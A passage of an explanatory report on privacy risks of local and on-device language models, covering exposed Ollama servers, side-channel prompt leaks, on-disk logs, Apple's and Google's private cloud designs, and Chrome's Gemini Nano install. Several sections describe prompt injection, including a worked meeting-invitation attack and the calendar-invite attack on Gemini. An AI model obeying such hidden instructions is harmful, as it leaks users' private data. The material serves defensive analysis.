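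Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 Ollama endpoints (addresses at which a server answers requests) and 1,221 llama.cpp endpoints on the public internet on 4 July 2026. Xu and colleagues ran their own daily scans for a year and found 16,059 Ollama servers on the last day, 13 February 2026, up from 10,473 at the start. The two methods differ, so the higher July figure doesn't prove that the number of Ollama servers doubled in five months.

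Counts over a longer period are much larger because servers come and go. Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses during the year, more than a quarter of them on only one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports a total of 175,108 over 293 days, with about 23,000 persistent servers producing most of the activity. Such totals can count one computer several times because many internet providers change their customers' addresses. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are exposed but doesn't explain the estimate. It also describes Ollama as open to the network by default, which matches the Docker version but contradicts what both Xu and colleagues and SentinelLABS report about the normal installation.

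It isn't clear how many of these servers are personal computers. Xu and colleagues looked at the names that network operators give to addresses. About 24% of the addresses had names that pointed to cloud or hosting companies, 6% had names that pointed to home connections, and 57% had no name. SentinelLABS classified servers by network type and placed 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same data differently, telecom and residential networks made up 32%. Telecom companies also host business servers, so the share of home computers is probably well below 56%, and the missing names suggest that it is above 6%.

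A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can list its models, use them at the owner's expense and even delete them, but Ollama has no function for reading other people's prompts. SentinelLABS reports that nearly half the servers it saw advertise "tool-calling", and warns that a stranger might be able to ask such a server for private documents. That would be a serious leak if documents were connected, but the label only describes what the model can do, and many of these servers may have no tools or documents attached.

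llama.cpp gives a more direct view of prompts, because its server has a debugging page that can show them. The security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers on the internet in March 2025, compared with the 80 that Trend Micro had found in an earlier survey. On 117 of the 400, anyone could read the debugging page. Fifty of those showed a standard test question about the uncertainty principle and 44 showed no prompt. A handful contained public documents or other test material. Three had long, sexually explicit role-play chats, and on two of these UpGuard recorded 952 different messages in a single day.

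This survey is the best evidence that such servers have leaked prompts, and it suggests that a few exposures are severe and many are harmless. However, it is more than a year and a half old, and about three times as many llama.cpp servers were exposed by July 2026.

In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let remote attackers read memory from any unpatched server they could reach. A specially prepared model file could make Ollama read past the end of the file's data and copy whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords, keys and other people's prompts. Such a flaw makes prompts left in memory a much bigger problem, because normally only a program on the same computer could read them. Cyera's advisory lists what an attacker could steal but doesn't identify any victims.

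Ollama has fixed the flaw, but many owners may not have installed the update. Xu and colleagues tracked five earlier flaws and found that at most 2.9% of the addresses with a vulnerable version had switched to a fixed one by the end of their study, while between 30% and 65% had disappeared from the scans. Some of the servers that disappeared may have been updated and then closed to the internet, which a scan cannot detect, but few of the servers that stayed online were updated.

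### Leaks through graphics chips and processors

Programs on the same computer share its chips, which can expose a conversation with a language model to another program even when the operating system keeps their memory separate. In January 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits published an attack called LeftoverLocals. Some graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, the researchers collected about 181 MB of leftover data for each answer from a 7-billion-parameter model running in llama.cpp, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy. The manufacturers have since issued fixes for many of the affected devices.

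In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered both prompts and answers through the main processor's cache, a fast memory that programs share. To process a token, a model first looks it up in a table that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The processor keeps recently used rows in the cache. A spy program that has opened the same model file can measure how quickly each row loads, and a fast load indicates that the model has just used that token.

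The model looks up the tokens of its answer one at a time, so the spy program also records their order. The model processes the tokens of the prompt together, which scrambles their order in the measurements. Some tokens are missing from the measurements, and others appear by mistake. Gao and colleagues therefore trained one language model to correct the answer and another to use the corrected answer to work out the order of the words in the prompt.

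Against llama.cpp, the attack recovered answers with an average accuracy of 94.8% and prompts with 82.7%, measured by how many characters would have to change to correct the text. Long prompts were much harder to recover. With one model, accuracy fell to 32% for prompts of about 200 tokens, although the reconstructed text usually still conveyed the meaning. The attack worked against all ten programs tested, including Ollama and LM Studio, when the model ran on the main processor. It also worked against nine of them when a graphics card did most of the computation, because those nine still use the main processor for the table.

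The spy program needs no administrator rights and never interacts with the chat program, so it could hide inside an ordinary-looking app. It must run on the victim's computer and be able to open the model file, and Gao and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on Intel desktop processors. An attacker would have little reason to use this method if ordinary malware could read saved chats. The attack is more relevant to people who don't save their chats, and to computers on which several user accounts share a model file.

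Programs could prevent this version of the attack by loading a private copy of the model instead of sharing the file in memory. In llama.cpp this made loading 17% slower, and it used about 32% more memory when two or more copies ran at once. Gao and colleagues reported the problem to the developers and said they were working together on fixes.

### One person on one laptop

Someone who uses a local model alone, keeps the server closed to the network and has no malware on her laptop can disregard most of these leaks, but malicious links are still a risk. Corona (July 2026) reported in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* that such a link could open llama.cpp's chat page and submit a message the user didn't write. If she has given the model tools, such as the ability to run commands, the message could instruct it to send her files elsewhere. By default, the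 page asks for permission before each tool use, so the attack works only if she approves it or has turned off the permission requests.

The main privacy risk for someone using Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp is the data the program saves on their computer. Murtuza installed all three on clean Windows and Linux systems, entered ten prompts in each and then examined the disks.

| Program | What remained on the disk |
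| --- | --- |
| LM Studio | All prompts and answers, with times and the name of the model |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at the command line, without the answers |
| llama.cpp | Prompts typed as part of the command that starts the program; nothing from an interactive chat |

LM Studio stores conversations as readable text until the user deletes them. Most people expect a chat history to be saved, but fewer are likely to expect copies of the documents they attach. LM Studio can keep both the file and the text it has extracted, and Murtuza found that these copies may survive after the user deletes the original document or the chat. The program also records requests from other software in a separate log that doesn't appear in the chat window.

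Ibrahim and colleagues found another copy of prompts in a plain-text log written by LM Studio. In the version they tested, a setting for logging sensitive data was on, and they could still read prompts in the log days later. After they turned the setting off and restarted the program, new prompts no longer appeared in any of the files they checked. This is probably the study's most useful finding for an ordinary owner, because a user who carefully deletes her chats could easily overlook the log.

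The same researchers found no prompts in Ollama's files, which seems to contradict Murtuza. The results probably differ because Ollama records prompts that a person types at the command line but not those sent by other software. Murtuza also tested a different version, from August 2025. Programs that send prompts to Ollama may keep their own history.

Malware can read these files, as it can any saved chats, and so can anyone who gets hold of the unlocked laptop. Disk encryption protects them if the laptop is stolen while switched off, but not once the owner has logged in. Using a local model instead of a cloud chatbot removes the provider's copy, but the owner must then protect several copies of her own, including some in folders she has never opened.

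A user can reduce the number of copies of her prompts by running llama.cpp in its interactive mode, which left none of the test prompts on the disk. Murtuza suggests that investigators might treat this choice as a sign that a suspect is technically skilled and perhaps aware of forensic methods. That would be weak evidence, because people also choose llama.cpp for its speed and small size, and wanting a private conversation is the usual reason for running a model locally. Murtuza also recommends that developers offer companies an optional, tamper-resistant log of every prompt and answer. On a work laptop, such a log would give the employer much the same record a cloud provider would have kept.

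## Phone assistants from Apple and Google

Most people use on-device models through Siri, Gemini or notification summaries. They don't choose the model, whereas someone who installs Ollama does and can check that it works offline. The operating system handles some requests on the phone and sends others to a server. Apple and Google have each built special servers for these requests, and both claim that the servers extend the phone's privacy protections into the cloud.

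### Which requests leave the phone

Siri can use models in three places under the system Apple presented in June 2026. According to The Next Web, simple tasks stay on the phone, moderately complex ones go to Apple's servers, and the hardest go to a model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google's data centres. Apple uses this model for complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", in which a model operates apps over several steps.

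The requests most likely to leave the phone are probably those that involve the most personal data. Setting a timer requires none, but "find the flight my sister mentioned and tell her whether I can pick her up" requires access to messages, the calendar and perhaps the user's location.

Apple's current models build on Google's Gemini technology, under a collaboration that Google (2026) and Apple announced in January. The arrangement doesn't involve sending Siri's requests to Google's Gemini service. Apple controls the software on the servers it uses in Google's data centres, and if its protections work, Google can't read the requests. By contrast, Siri's link to ChatGPT, which Apple added in December 2024, passes questions to OpenAI, outside Apple's protected servers, if the user gives permission. At launch, Apple said that OpenAI would not store these requests unless the user had signed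 in to a ChatGPT account, in which case ChatGPT's own terms applied.

App developers can also decide where data goes. Apple lets them use its on-device model through a programming interface called Foundation Models. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) points out that since June 2026 developers can select Apple's servers or another company's model instead, even when the phone's model hasn't failed.

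On Android, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano for apps, so they don't each need their own copy of the model. AICore keeps one app's requests separate from another's and, according to Google, doesn't retain the input or the answer. However, the app that made the request still receives the answer and may save or upload it.

Google's Magic Cue and Recorder app supplement Gemini Nano with a protected server system called Private AI Compute. Magic Cue suggests relevant details from a user's messages and other apps. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the servers make these suggestions more timely on Pixel 10 phones and let Recorder summarise transcripts in more languages. A request can therefore leave the phone because of the language someone speaks, even if the task is simple.

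Private AI Compute doesn't cover everything that Gemini does on a phone. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists it among the protections for features that work in the background, such as Magic Cue, but says that many other features use the same infrastructure as Google's existing products. That infrastructure appears to be Google's ordinary cloud. If so, Google's usual retention terms for Gemini chats matter more for those features than any special server design.

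Both companies describe fallback by type of task or by feature, and neither gives a rule that would let a user predict whether a particular request will stay on the phone.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that its phones can't handle. An ordinary cloud provider promises not to misuse the prompts it can read. Apple's design is meant to prevent its staff from reading them at all, and to let the phone check the server's software before it sends anything. A request goes through five steps:

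1. The phone assembles the prompt, including any messages or files the task needs.
2. The phone checks the servers that might handle the request. Each provides an *attestation*, a statement signed by its hardware that identifies the software it is running. The identification takes the form of a *measurement*, a short fingerprint computed from the software, which changes if anyone alters the program. The phone accepts a server only if its measurements appear in a public log to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't secretly remove them.
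3. The phone encrypts the prompt with keys that only those servers hold, and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the prompt, while Apple receives the prompt without the address.
4. A server decrypts the prompt in its memory, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. Apple has left out the remote login and general-purpose logging that administrators normally use to investigate problems on a server.
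5. The server deletes the prompt and the answer.

The relay is part of what Apple calls *non-targetability*. An attacker who took over one server should not be able to steer a particular person's requests to it, and would have to attack much of the system to be confident of intercepting those requests.

Longer conversations complicate the promise to keep nothing. Chung and Badhe describe a version of the service that saves the key-value cache between a user's turns. The cache is encrypted, and Apple's servers can't read it until the phone supplies the keys. This is much more private than a readable chat log, but some encrypted data remains after an answer.

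Researchers can look for flaws in the system without getting permission to enter a data centre. Apple publishes the programs its servers run, along with tools for testing them in a virtual machine on a Mac. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also promises researchers access to live servers at Google in a research mode.

The move to Google's data centres made these protections harder to provide, because Apple does not design the chips or control the building there. The servers combine Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine to make it harder to add a modified one undetected. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must use hardware from at least two independent vendors.

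Not all of these protections were in place when Apple announced the expansion. Apple said it would phase them in during a preview period over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the companies had not disclosed which of Google's data-centre regions were involved, and that Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own system in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design in which the phone connects through a relay to a server whose memory is encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine. That server passes the request to Google's AI chips, which run a Gemini model. Another server checks the answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone. The phone uses an anonymous token to prove that it is entitled to use the service, so the user's identity isn't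 sent with the prompt.

The two systems look similar to a phone's user, but in 2025 they differed in who could check the software. Google's phones relied on Google's internal systems to verify the attestations. Google published only fingerprints of its programs, which can show whether two copies of a program are identical but not what the program does.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September the company published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of another audit. Phones will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

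| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Apple chips; Intel and Nvidia chips at Google for the largest model | Google's AI chips and AMD processors |
| Hiding the user's address | Relay run by another company | Relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly |
| Data kept after an answer | None, except an encrypted cache in longer conversations | None in the 2025 design; encrypted long-term memory planned |
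| Software open to outsiders | Published programs and research tools | Fingerprints in 2025; public software record from September 2026 |

The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), set out a plan for the service to keep a user's context between tasks instead of erasing it all after each one, as it had until then. Google intends to store the context in an encrypted database, with the keys only on the user's devices. For each request, the phone would open an encrypted channel to a protected server, which would decrypt the data, use it, add anything new and encrypt it again. Pogorelec notes that Google presents uses such as continuing a conversation on another device as possibilities, not available features.

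With long-term memory, an attacker could gain more by breaking into a server. A break-in at a server that keeps no data between requests exposes the requests being processed at that moment. If the assistant had long-term memory, each of those requests could bring much more of someone's history into the server, even though the stored copy stays encrypted the rest of the time.

### What outside reviewers found

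The security company NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing Private AI Compute for Google between April and September 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reported 11 findings, rating three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws could let an attacker overload the software but didn't expose anyone's data.

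The third medium finding concerns timing. The phone contacts one server to get an anonymous token and another to submit the request. If only one person is using the service then, Google could match the two events and identify who sent the prompt. Google replied that the service has enough simultaneous users to make this difficult. Anderson and colleagues agreed that this helps, but considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, partly because a lone insider might be able to exploit it undetected.

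They also noticed that Google didn't pad messages before encrypting them, so a network observer could see how long each request and answer was. The Whisper Leak study exploited a similar weakness in chatbots. On a phone, the timing of a request might also show that a call or an email had just arrived, if the phone immediately sent it to be summarized.

The reviewers' most important conclusion is that Google as an organisation could still expose user data if it decided to, although they found strong protection against a rogue employee. In the design they examined, Google could approve a modified server that copied every prompt. It also designs the AI chips, which must process readable data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but it is far too slow for a modern language model.

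Anderson and colleagues thought the most plausible way to link a prompt to a person was for a court to order Google and one of its relay companies to work together. They expected Google's plans for public verification to make even this cooperation detectable. Such an order would differ from the one in the ChatGPT case because it would have to capture future requests and couldn't recover prompts that the service had already deleted.

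NCC Group's review has important gaps. It excluded the AMD security platform and the phone apps, and for some claims the reviewers relied on Google's statements or on a demonstration over a shared screen. At the time, only Google and auditors it gave access to could check whether someone had compromised the servers.

Apple's system allows more independent inspection, but the formal examination of it that Chung and Badhe cite covered only the controls for preparing servers and didn't test how the AI service handles requests.

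Researchers have also attacked the kind of hardware that both systems depend on. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on protected computing with Intel and AMD processors. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and the researchers showed that this could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips.

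The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and the team didn't attack Apple's or Google's services. Intel and AMD don't design these features to stop physical attacks. But the people who run the data centre are best placed to carry out the attack, and they are the people the technology is supposed to keep out. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors is a sensible response, because a forged Intel signature alone should not be enough to get a fake server accepted.

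If the hardware is sound, attestation shows that a particular program is running unmodified on a genuine machine, but it doesn't prove that the server is private. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* acknowledges that users would also need to see the source code to trust what the program does with their data. Even a perfect program can't detect whether the phone sent forty messages when four would have been enough, and it has no control over another company's service once the assistant has passed information to it.

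### An audit of four systems

Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, tried to assess what vendors have documented about these wider problems. They published their audit in June 2026 and later revised it, adding some sources from September. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, they argue that local inference alone doesn't guarantee privacy. They identify six ways an assistant can violate privacy even if its model runs only on the device.

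| Failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Access expansion: an app or assistant reaches data outside its task | An app without permission to read email gets its contents through the assistant |
| Context collapse: information from one part of life affects another | A message to a friend shapes a reply to a manager |
| Inference amplification: the assistant creates a sensitive fact that no source stated | Appointments and receipts together point to a pregnancy |
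| Persistence and secondary use: data remains available after the task | A summary survives the deletion of the message |
| Actionable disclosure: the assistant acts on information it should not have used | A follow-up email mentions a colleague's medical leave |
| Governance drift: the rules change after someone has reviewed them | An update gives the assistant access to more apps |

Their rubric scores five kinds of protection from 0 to 3. A system gets 0 only if positive evidence shows that a protection is missing or contradicted. Broad settings or general policies earn 1, a specific documented design can earn 2, and 3 requires enforcement backed by tests. For the data an assistant uses, for example, a system reaches 2 if it limits the sources for each task and shows them to the user. To reach 3, it also needs evidence that it blocks prohibited sources. If the documents leave an important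 point open, the result is "undetermined", not 0.

Chung and Badhe applied the rubric to Apple's on-device programming interface as it stood in 2025, Private Cloud Compute, AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable snapshots of the screen.

| Protection | Apple on-device interface | Private Cloud Compute | AICore with Gemini Nano | Microsoft Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
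| Limits on the data used | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on combining data and drawing inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice and control of tools and fallback | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability and control of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

The main finding, in the fourth row, is that the audit could not determine from public documents whether any of the four systems gives people adequate notice and control when it calls a tool or sends data elsewhere. A score of 1 requires a system to ask the user or an administrator for confirmation, or to give notice of the action or the route. A score of 2 requires notice at the time of use, including notice when a sensitive source has influenced the result.

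Apple lets users export a report of the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute. Chung and Badhe consider this insufficient because users can see the report only after the requests are sent, and it doesn't warn them beforehand. They ask vendors to specify what triggers a notice, who sees it and when, what data leaves the device and where it goes, and to provide a record that the notice appeared.

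The scores measure how thoroughly each system is documented, not how private it is. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical scores, although Private Cloud Compute is designed to delete requests and Recall to keep a history. Both earn a 2 for retention because Apple and Microsoft document their approaches in detail.

Chung and Badhe tested no devices, recorded no network traffic and interviewed no users. A company may have built a protection it never described, or described one that doesn't work. Chung and Badhe also developed the rubric using the same four systems they scored, so it isn't clear how well it would work on others.

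To check the scoring, one author and a colleague rated the four systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 ratings. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds because 12 of the 20 ratings are in rows where every system received the same result. They disagreed only on AICore's accountability, which the author rated 1 and the colleague rated "undetermined". The published table uses the stricter result, to Google's disadvantage.

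The choice of systems is harder to defend. The audit includes Apple's private servers but not Google's, even though Google had published a description and an outside review of them. Chung and Badhe acknowledge that this limits any comparison between vendors. They also left out the complete assistants, so neither Siri nor Gemini has a score. These omissions don't undermine their central point, which is based on the vendors' own documents and which anyone can check by looking for the missing notices.

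### Facts that no single app held

An assistant is useful because it can connect information from different apps. Suppose the calendar contains "Thursday 9:00, Dr Osei", the inbox has a receipt for folic acid, and a text to a sister says "don't tell Mum yet". A stranger who saw only one of these would learn fairly little. An assistant that reads all three can conclude that the user is probably pregnant, which may not have been written anywhere on the phone.

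App permissions don't control what an assistant infers by combining data from different apps. A user may allow it to read the calendar and the email without meaning to let it combine them, save the conclusion or mention it in a message a month later. In Nissenbaum's terms, each source has its own norms for how information is shared, but the conclusion has no established norms. The conclusion may also be wrong, since a receipt in the user's email, for example, could have been for someone else.

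The conclusion becomes more dangerous when the assistant can send things. Language models receive the user's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of tokens, and have no fully reliable way to tell them apart. *Prompt injection* exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. An attack on a phone assistant could work like this:

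1. A stranger sends a meeting invitation with an agenda. Near the end, the agenda tells the assistant to email the user's private notes about the meeting to an outside address.
2. The user asks the assistant to prepare for the meeting.
3. The assistant gathers the invitation, related emails and notes into one prompt.
4. The model treats the sentence in the agenda as an instruction and asks the email app to send the notes.

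The attack uses the assistant's existing permission to read the notes and send email, so the stranger doesn't have to break into the phone. Running the model locally doesn't help, because the harm comes afterwards, when an ordinary email leaves the phone.

Chung and Badhe give a similar meeting as an example but did not test it. In August 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that the method works by attacking Gemini through calendar invitations. When a user asked about upcoming events, hidden instructions in an invitation's title could make Gemini delete calendar entries, operate smart-home devices or open a web address that revealed the user's location. Google said that it had introduced new defences after the researchers reported the problem. Those attacks targeted Gemini in the cloud, and there is less evidence about how easily an attacker could control the small models that run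 on phones. Smaller models may be worse at resisting hidden instructions, but they also tend to have fewer tools.

The safest defence is to limit what the assistant can do, regardless of the model's output. In the meeting example, software outside the model could block text in an agenda from adding a recipient to an email. Google lets Gemini automate only the apps a user has allowed, and designed it to ask for confirmation before a purchase. However, a user who confirms many actions a day may stop reading the requests, and an assistant can cause harm without buying anything. When Google described these controls in 2026, it was still adding more protections to Android against prompt injection.

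### Google's vault for joined data

A collection of connected facts is also a valuable target for people who write malware. In October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a protected area on Android phones for the data a personal assistant uses. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) explains that such an assistant may keep a "knowledge graph", a database that links people and events across emails, messages, calendars and apps.

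AISeal puts this database in a separate virtual machine. A small program called a hypervisor runs beneath Android and prevents Android from reading the virtual machine's memory. Malware that takes complete control of Android should still be unable to open the database. This is stronger than the usual separation between apps, which depends on Android being secure. Google reports that its hypervisor has a SESIP Level 5 certificate, the first for security software designed for mass-market electronics. The certificate doesn't cover the software built on top of the hypervisor.

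The design could also allow the assistant and the language model to run inside the vault. The assistant could search the database, have the model summarise tomorrow's schedule and release only the summary to Android. But Ang and Jiang describe running models inside the vault through AICore as a future integration. Until then, personal data presumably has to leave the vault before Gemini Nano can process it.

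Isolation can't protect an answer once it appears on the screen, where malware in control of Android could read it. It also doesn't solve prompt injection. A malicious email would enter the vault with the rest of the inbox, and the assistant would read it there. The controls on what may leave the vault could catch an attempt to send out the whole database, but a short message containing one private fact may look like a normal answer.

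### Hiding the model from the phone's owner

The same kind of isolation can hide a company's language model from the phone's owner. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a system to do this in *TZ-LLM*. They argue that a model may cost millions of dollars to develop, and that a curious user or a malicious app could copy it from a phone.

TZ-LLM uses TrustZone, a feature of the Arm processors in most phones that divides the device into a normal part and a secure part. It keeps the model's file encrypted in storage and decrypts the parameters only in the secure part's memory, which an ordinary operating system such as Android can't access. It also hides the key-value cache and other intermediate results, because they might help someone reconstruct the model.

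Protecting a whole language model this way used to be impractical. In a simple version with an 8-billion-parameter model, setting up the secure memory and loading the model added 11.6 seconds before the first token. Wang and colleagues load and decrypt the parameters while the model is computing, and let the secure part share the phone's AI chip. On a test board, this cut the simple version's wait for the first token by 76% to 91%. Compared with an unprotected model that used the same loading method, the wait was 5% to 28% longer on average, and the model generated text 1% to 5% more slowly. The design doesn't cover physical or side-channel attacks.

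A company with a valuable model has a legitimate reason to encrypt the model's files and run them in secure memory, but this would also make it harder for researchers to examine what a phone does with its owner's data. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, the study of model files on an iPhone system, depended on finding and reading such files. Without that access, researchers could still try different inputs and watch the outputs, but they might not notice a classifier that runs in the background and never shows its results. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) had already warned that closed designs make it harder for outsiders to verify security and leave owners dependent on the vendor's protections.

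Apple's private servers show that strong isolation doesn't require secret software. A phone maker could keep a model's parameters encrypted while publishing the code around the model, including the parts that select its data and receive its answers. That code usually reveals more about privacy than the parameters do. TZ-LLM is a research prototype, and the measurements don't show that any phone maker uses it.

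### What assistants actually transmit

Network measurements could test some of the companies' claims, but few exist. The most relevant comes from Yoav Magid of the security company Lumia, who intercepted Siri's traffic on a Mac and presented the results in August 2025. When he asked about the weather, Siri sent Apple his location and information about weather apps on the computer. When he dictated a WhatsApp message, Siri sent the text and the recipient's phone number to Apple servers that were not part of Private Cloud Compute. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption starts only when the app receives the text.

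Apple told Lumia that the WhatsApp result came from the way other companies' apps use Siri, not from Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its newer AI features. That distinction would mean little to someone dictating a private message, who is speaking to a single assistant. The finding shows that a well-protected server path can exist alongside an older, less protected one. It doesn't show what the rebuilt Siri of 2026 sends, because Apple has changed both the models and the system around them.

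Encryption prevents researchers from reading most of this traffic without special access to the device, but counting requests is easier. Pixel phones record connections to Private AI Compute in a network log, and Apple's exported reports list requests to Private Cloud Compute. A researcher could give each phone the same few hundred everyday requests and use these records to count how many left the device. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the 2026 assistants, so outsiders don't know how often these "on-device" assistants send requests to the cloud.

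## Chrome's automatic installation of Gemini Nano

Google's Chrome browser downloaded a language model in the background onto many desktop computers whose owners had not asked for one. The model, a version of Gemini Nano, takes up about 4 GB. People who use Siri or Gemini, by contrast, know that they are talking to an assistant.

### A new profile and a 4 GB file

In May 2026, Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, published the most detailed evidence in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April he created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A script opened each site and waited five minutes, and nobody used the keyboard or mouse in that profile. By 29 April the profile contained 4 GB of model files.

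macOS keeps a log of every file that a program creates, moves or deletes, and Chrome can't edit this log. Hanff used it to reconstruct what happened on 24 April.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16:38:54 | Chrome creates a folder for the model |
| 16:47:22 | Chrome starts unpacking the model, along with a list of revoked security certificates and other browser data |
| 16:53:22 | Chrome moves the model to its final location and registers four smaller models |

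The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's records show that it had measured the Mac's graphics memory to decide whether the computer qualified. A website can start the same download, but only after the user clicks or types, so the sites in the audit are unlikely to have started it.

Hanff also wrote that Chrome downloads the file again if the user deletes it. He relied on reports from Windows users rather than his own test, but an Engadget reporter confirmed the claim in *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, after deleting the folder on a Mac and seeing the file return several minutes later. A second Mac did not have the file until shortly after a Chrome update, and a colleague's laptop did not have it. In *Google may have downloaded a 4GB AI model to your system*, Weinstein (2026) found no model on one of his Linux computers, but gained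 about 4 GB of space on a new Mac when he turned off AI features he had never used.

Google hasn't said how many computers received the model. Hanff's figures of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion are illustrations, and the lowest may be closest to the real number. The bot-detection company DataDome reports in *How Chrome's New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* that only 4% of the web traffic it observed came from devices able to run Chrome's summarising feature, which uses Gemini Nano. If 4% of Chrome's roughly 3.5 billion users had such a device, that would be about 140 million people. This estimate is rough because web traffic is a poor measure of user numbers and DataDome couldn't classify 46% of the traffic.

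### The off switch

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano for Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers without sending users' data to the cloud. Chrome automatically removes the model if the device runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google began rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads.

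The switch addresses part of the complaint. Hanff had written that deleting the model would be permanent only if the user changed experimental settings, used tools meant for companies or uninstalled Chrome, and Engadget pointed out that he seemed to have missed the switch, which is simpler. But users won't look for a switch unless they know the model exists. When Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome at Google, told the press that users could opt out, Hanff replied that Chrome had shown him the setting only after downloading the model. His evidence is that one feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off, controlled both the background download and the settings page.

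Google could have asked users the first time they tried an AI feature, as Hanff suggests. This would work well for writing help but badly for scam warnings, because users don't request those before visiting a site, and the model takes several minutes to download. Asking once when Chrome starts would solve that problem.

### Installing, running and sending

Press coverage often treated the installation as if it were surveillance. Three separate things could happen on the computer, and the evidence for each is different.

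| Action | Evidence from Hanff's test |
| --- | --- |
| Installing the model | Strong: the operating system and Chrome both recorded it |
| Running it on the user's data | None: Chrome appears to have run the model once to check that it worked |
| Sending the user's data to Google | None: the test traced files on the disk, not the contents of network traffic |

An unused model file collects no data about the computer's owner. The objection is that Google stored it on the owner's disk without permission, which European law treats as a privacy matter even when no data leaves the device.

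### The argument over Article 5(3)

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, applies to any information that someone stores on a user's device or reads from it. The user must first be given clear information and must consent, unless the only purpose is to transmit a communication or the storage is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule applies even if the information isn't personal data, and that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

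Hanff argues that the installation is a direct breach because the model is stored information, the user never agreed to it, and Chrome works without it. Engadget and Weinstein found no model on some computers, which supports the last point.

Google's statement doesn't address the law, but the company could argue that people who install a browser expect it to update itself. According to Hanff's log, Chrome unpacked a list of revoked certificates, which helps it reject fake websites, in the same minutes as the model. Hardly anyone would want Chrome to ask permission to install that list. If scam warnings are also part of a safe browser, the model behind them might count as an expected update too. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* adds that Google's documentation already mentioned background downloads of AI models.

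This defence has problems. Under *Planet49*, a sentence in a help page does not count as consent. The exception also requires strict necessity, but Chrome warned people about dangerous sites for years without a language model. The same file powers writing help, which is unrelated to security. Hanff's reading of Article 5(3) therefore looks stronger than the likely defence, although a court might hesitate to apply a rule known mainly for governing cookies to a browser's own components.

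His claims under the General Data Protection Regulation are weaker, because that law covers only personal data. The model's parameters contain nothing about the person whose disk they are on. The regulation becomes relevant if Chrome links the hardware check to a user, or when the model processes what someone has written.

No regulator or court appears to have acted on the Chrome installation. National authorities could act under the ePrivacy rules without waiting for Ireland's regulator, which leads most of Google's data-protection cases. France's regulator, for instance, fined Google €325 million in September 2025, partly over cookies.

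Recent cases against Google concern other practices. Ireland's regulator fined the company €403 million in September 2026 over location data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). A California judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged tracking of email, chat and video calls, but let the plaintiffs revise it. The plaintiffs hadn't specified what data Google accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. A complaint about Chrome's model would face the same difficulty if it alleged spying, but not if it alleged only that the model was stored without consent. On 1 December, American parents and students sued to make Google disable AI features in its school products (Tech Justice Law, *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*).

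### The AI Mode button

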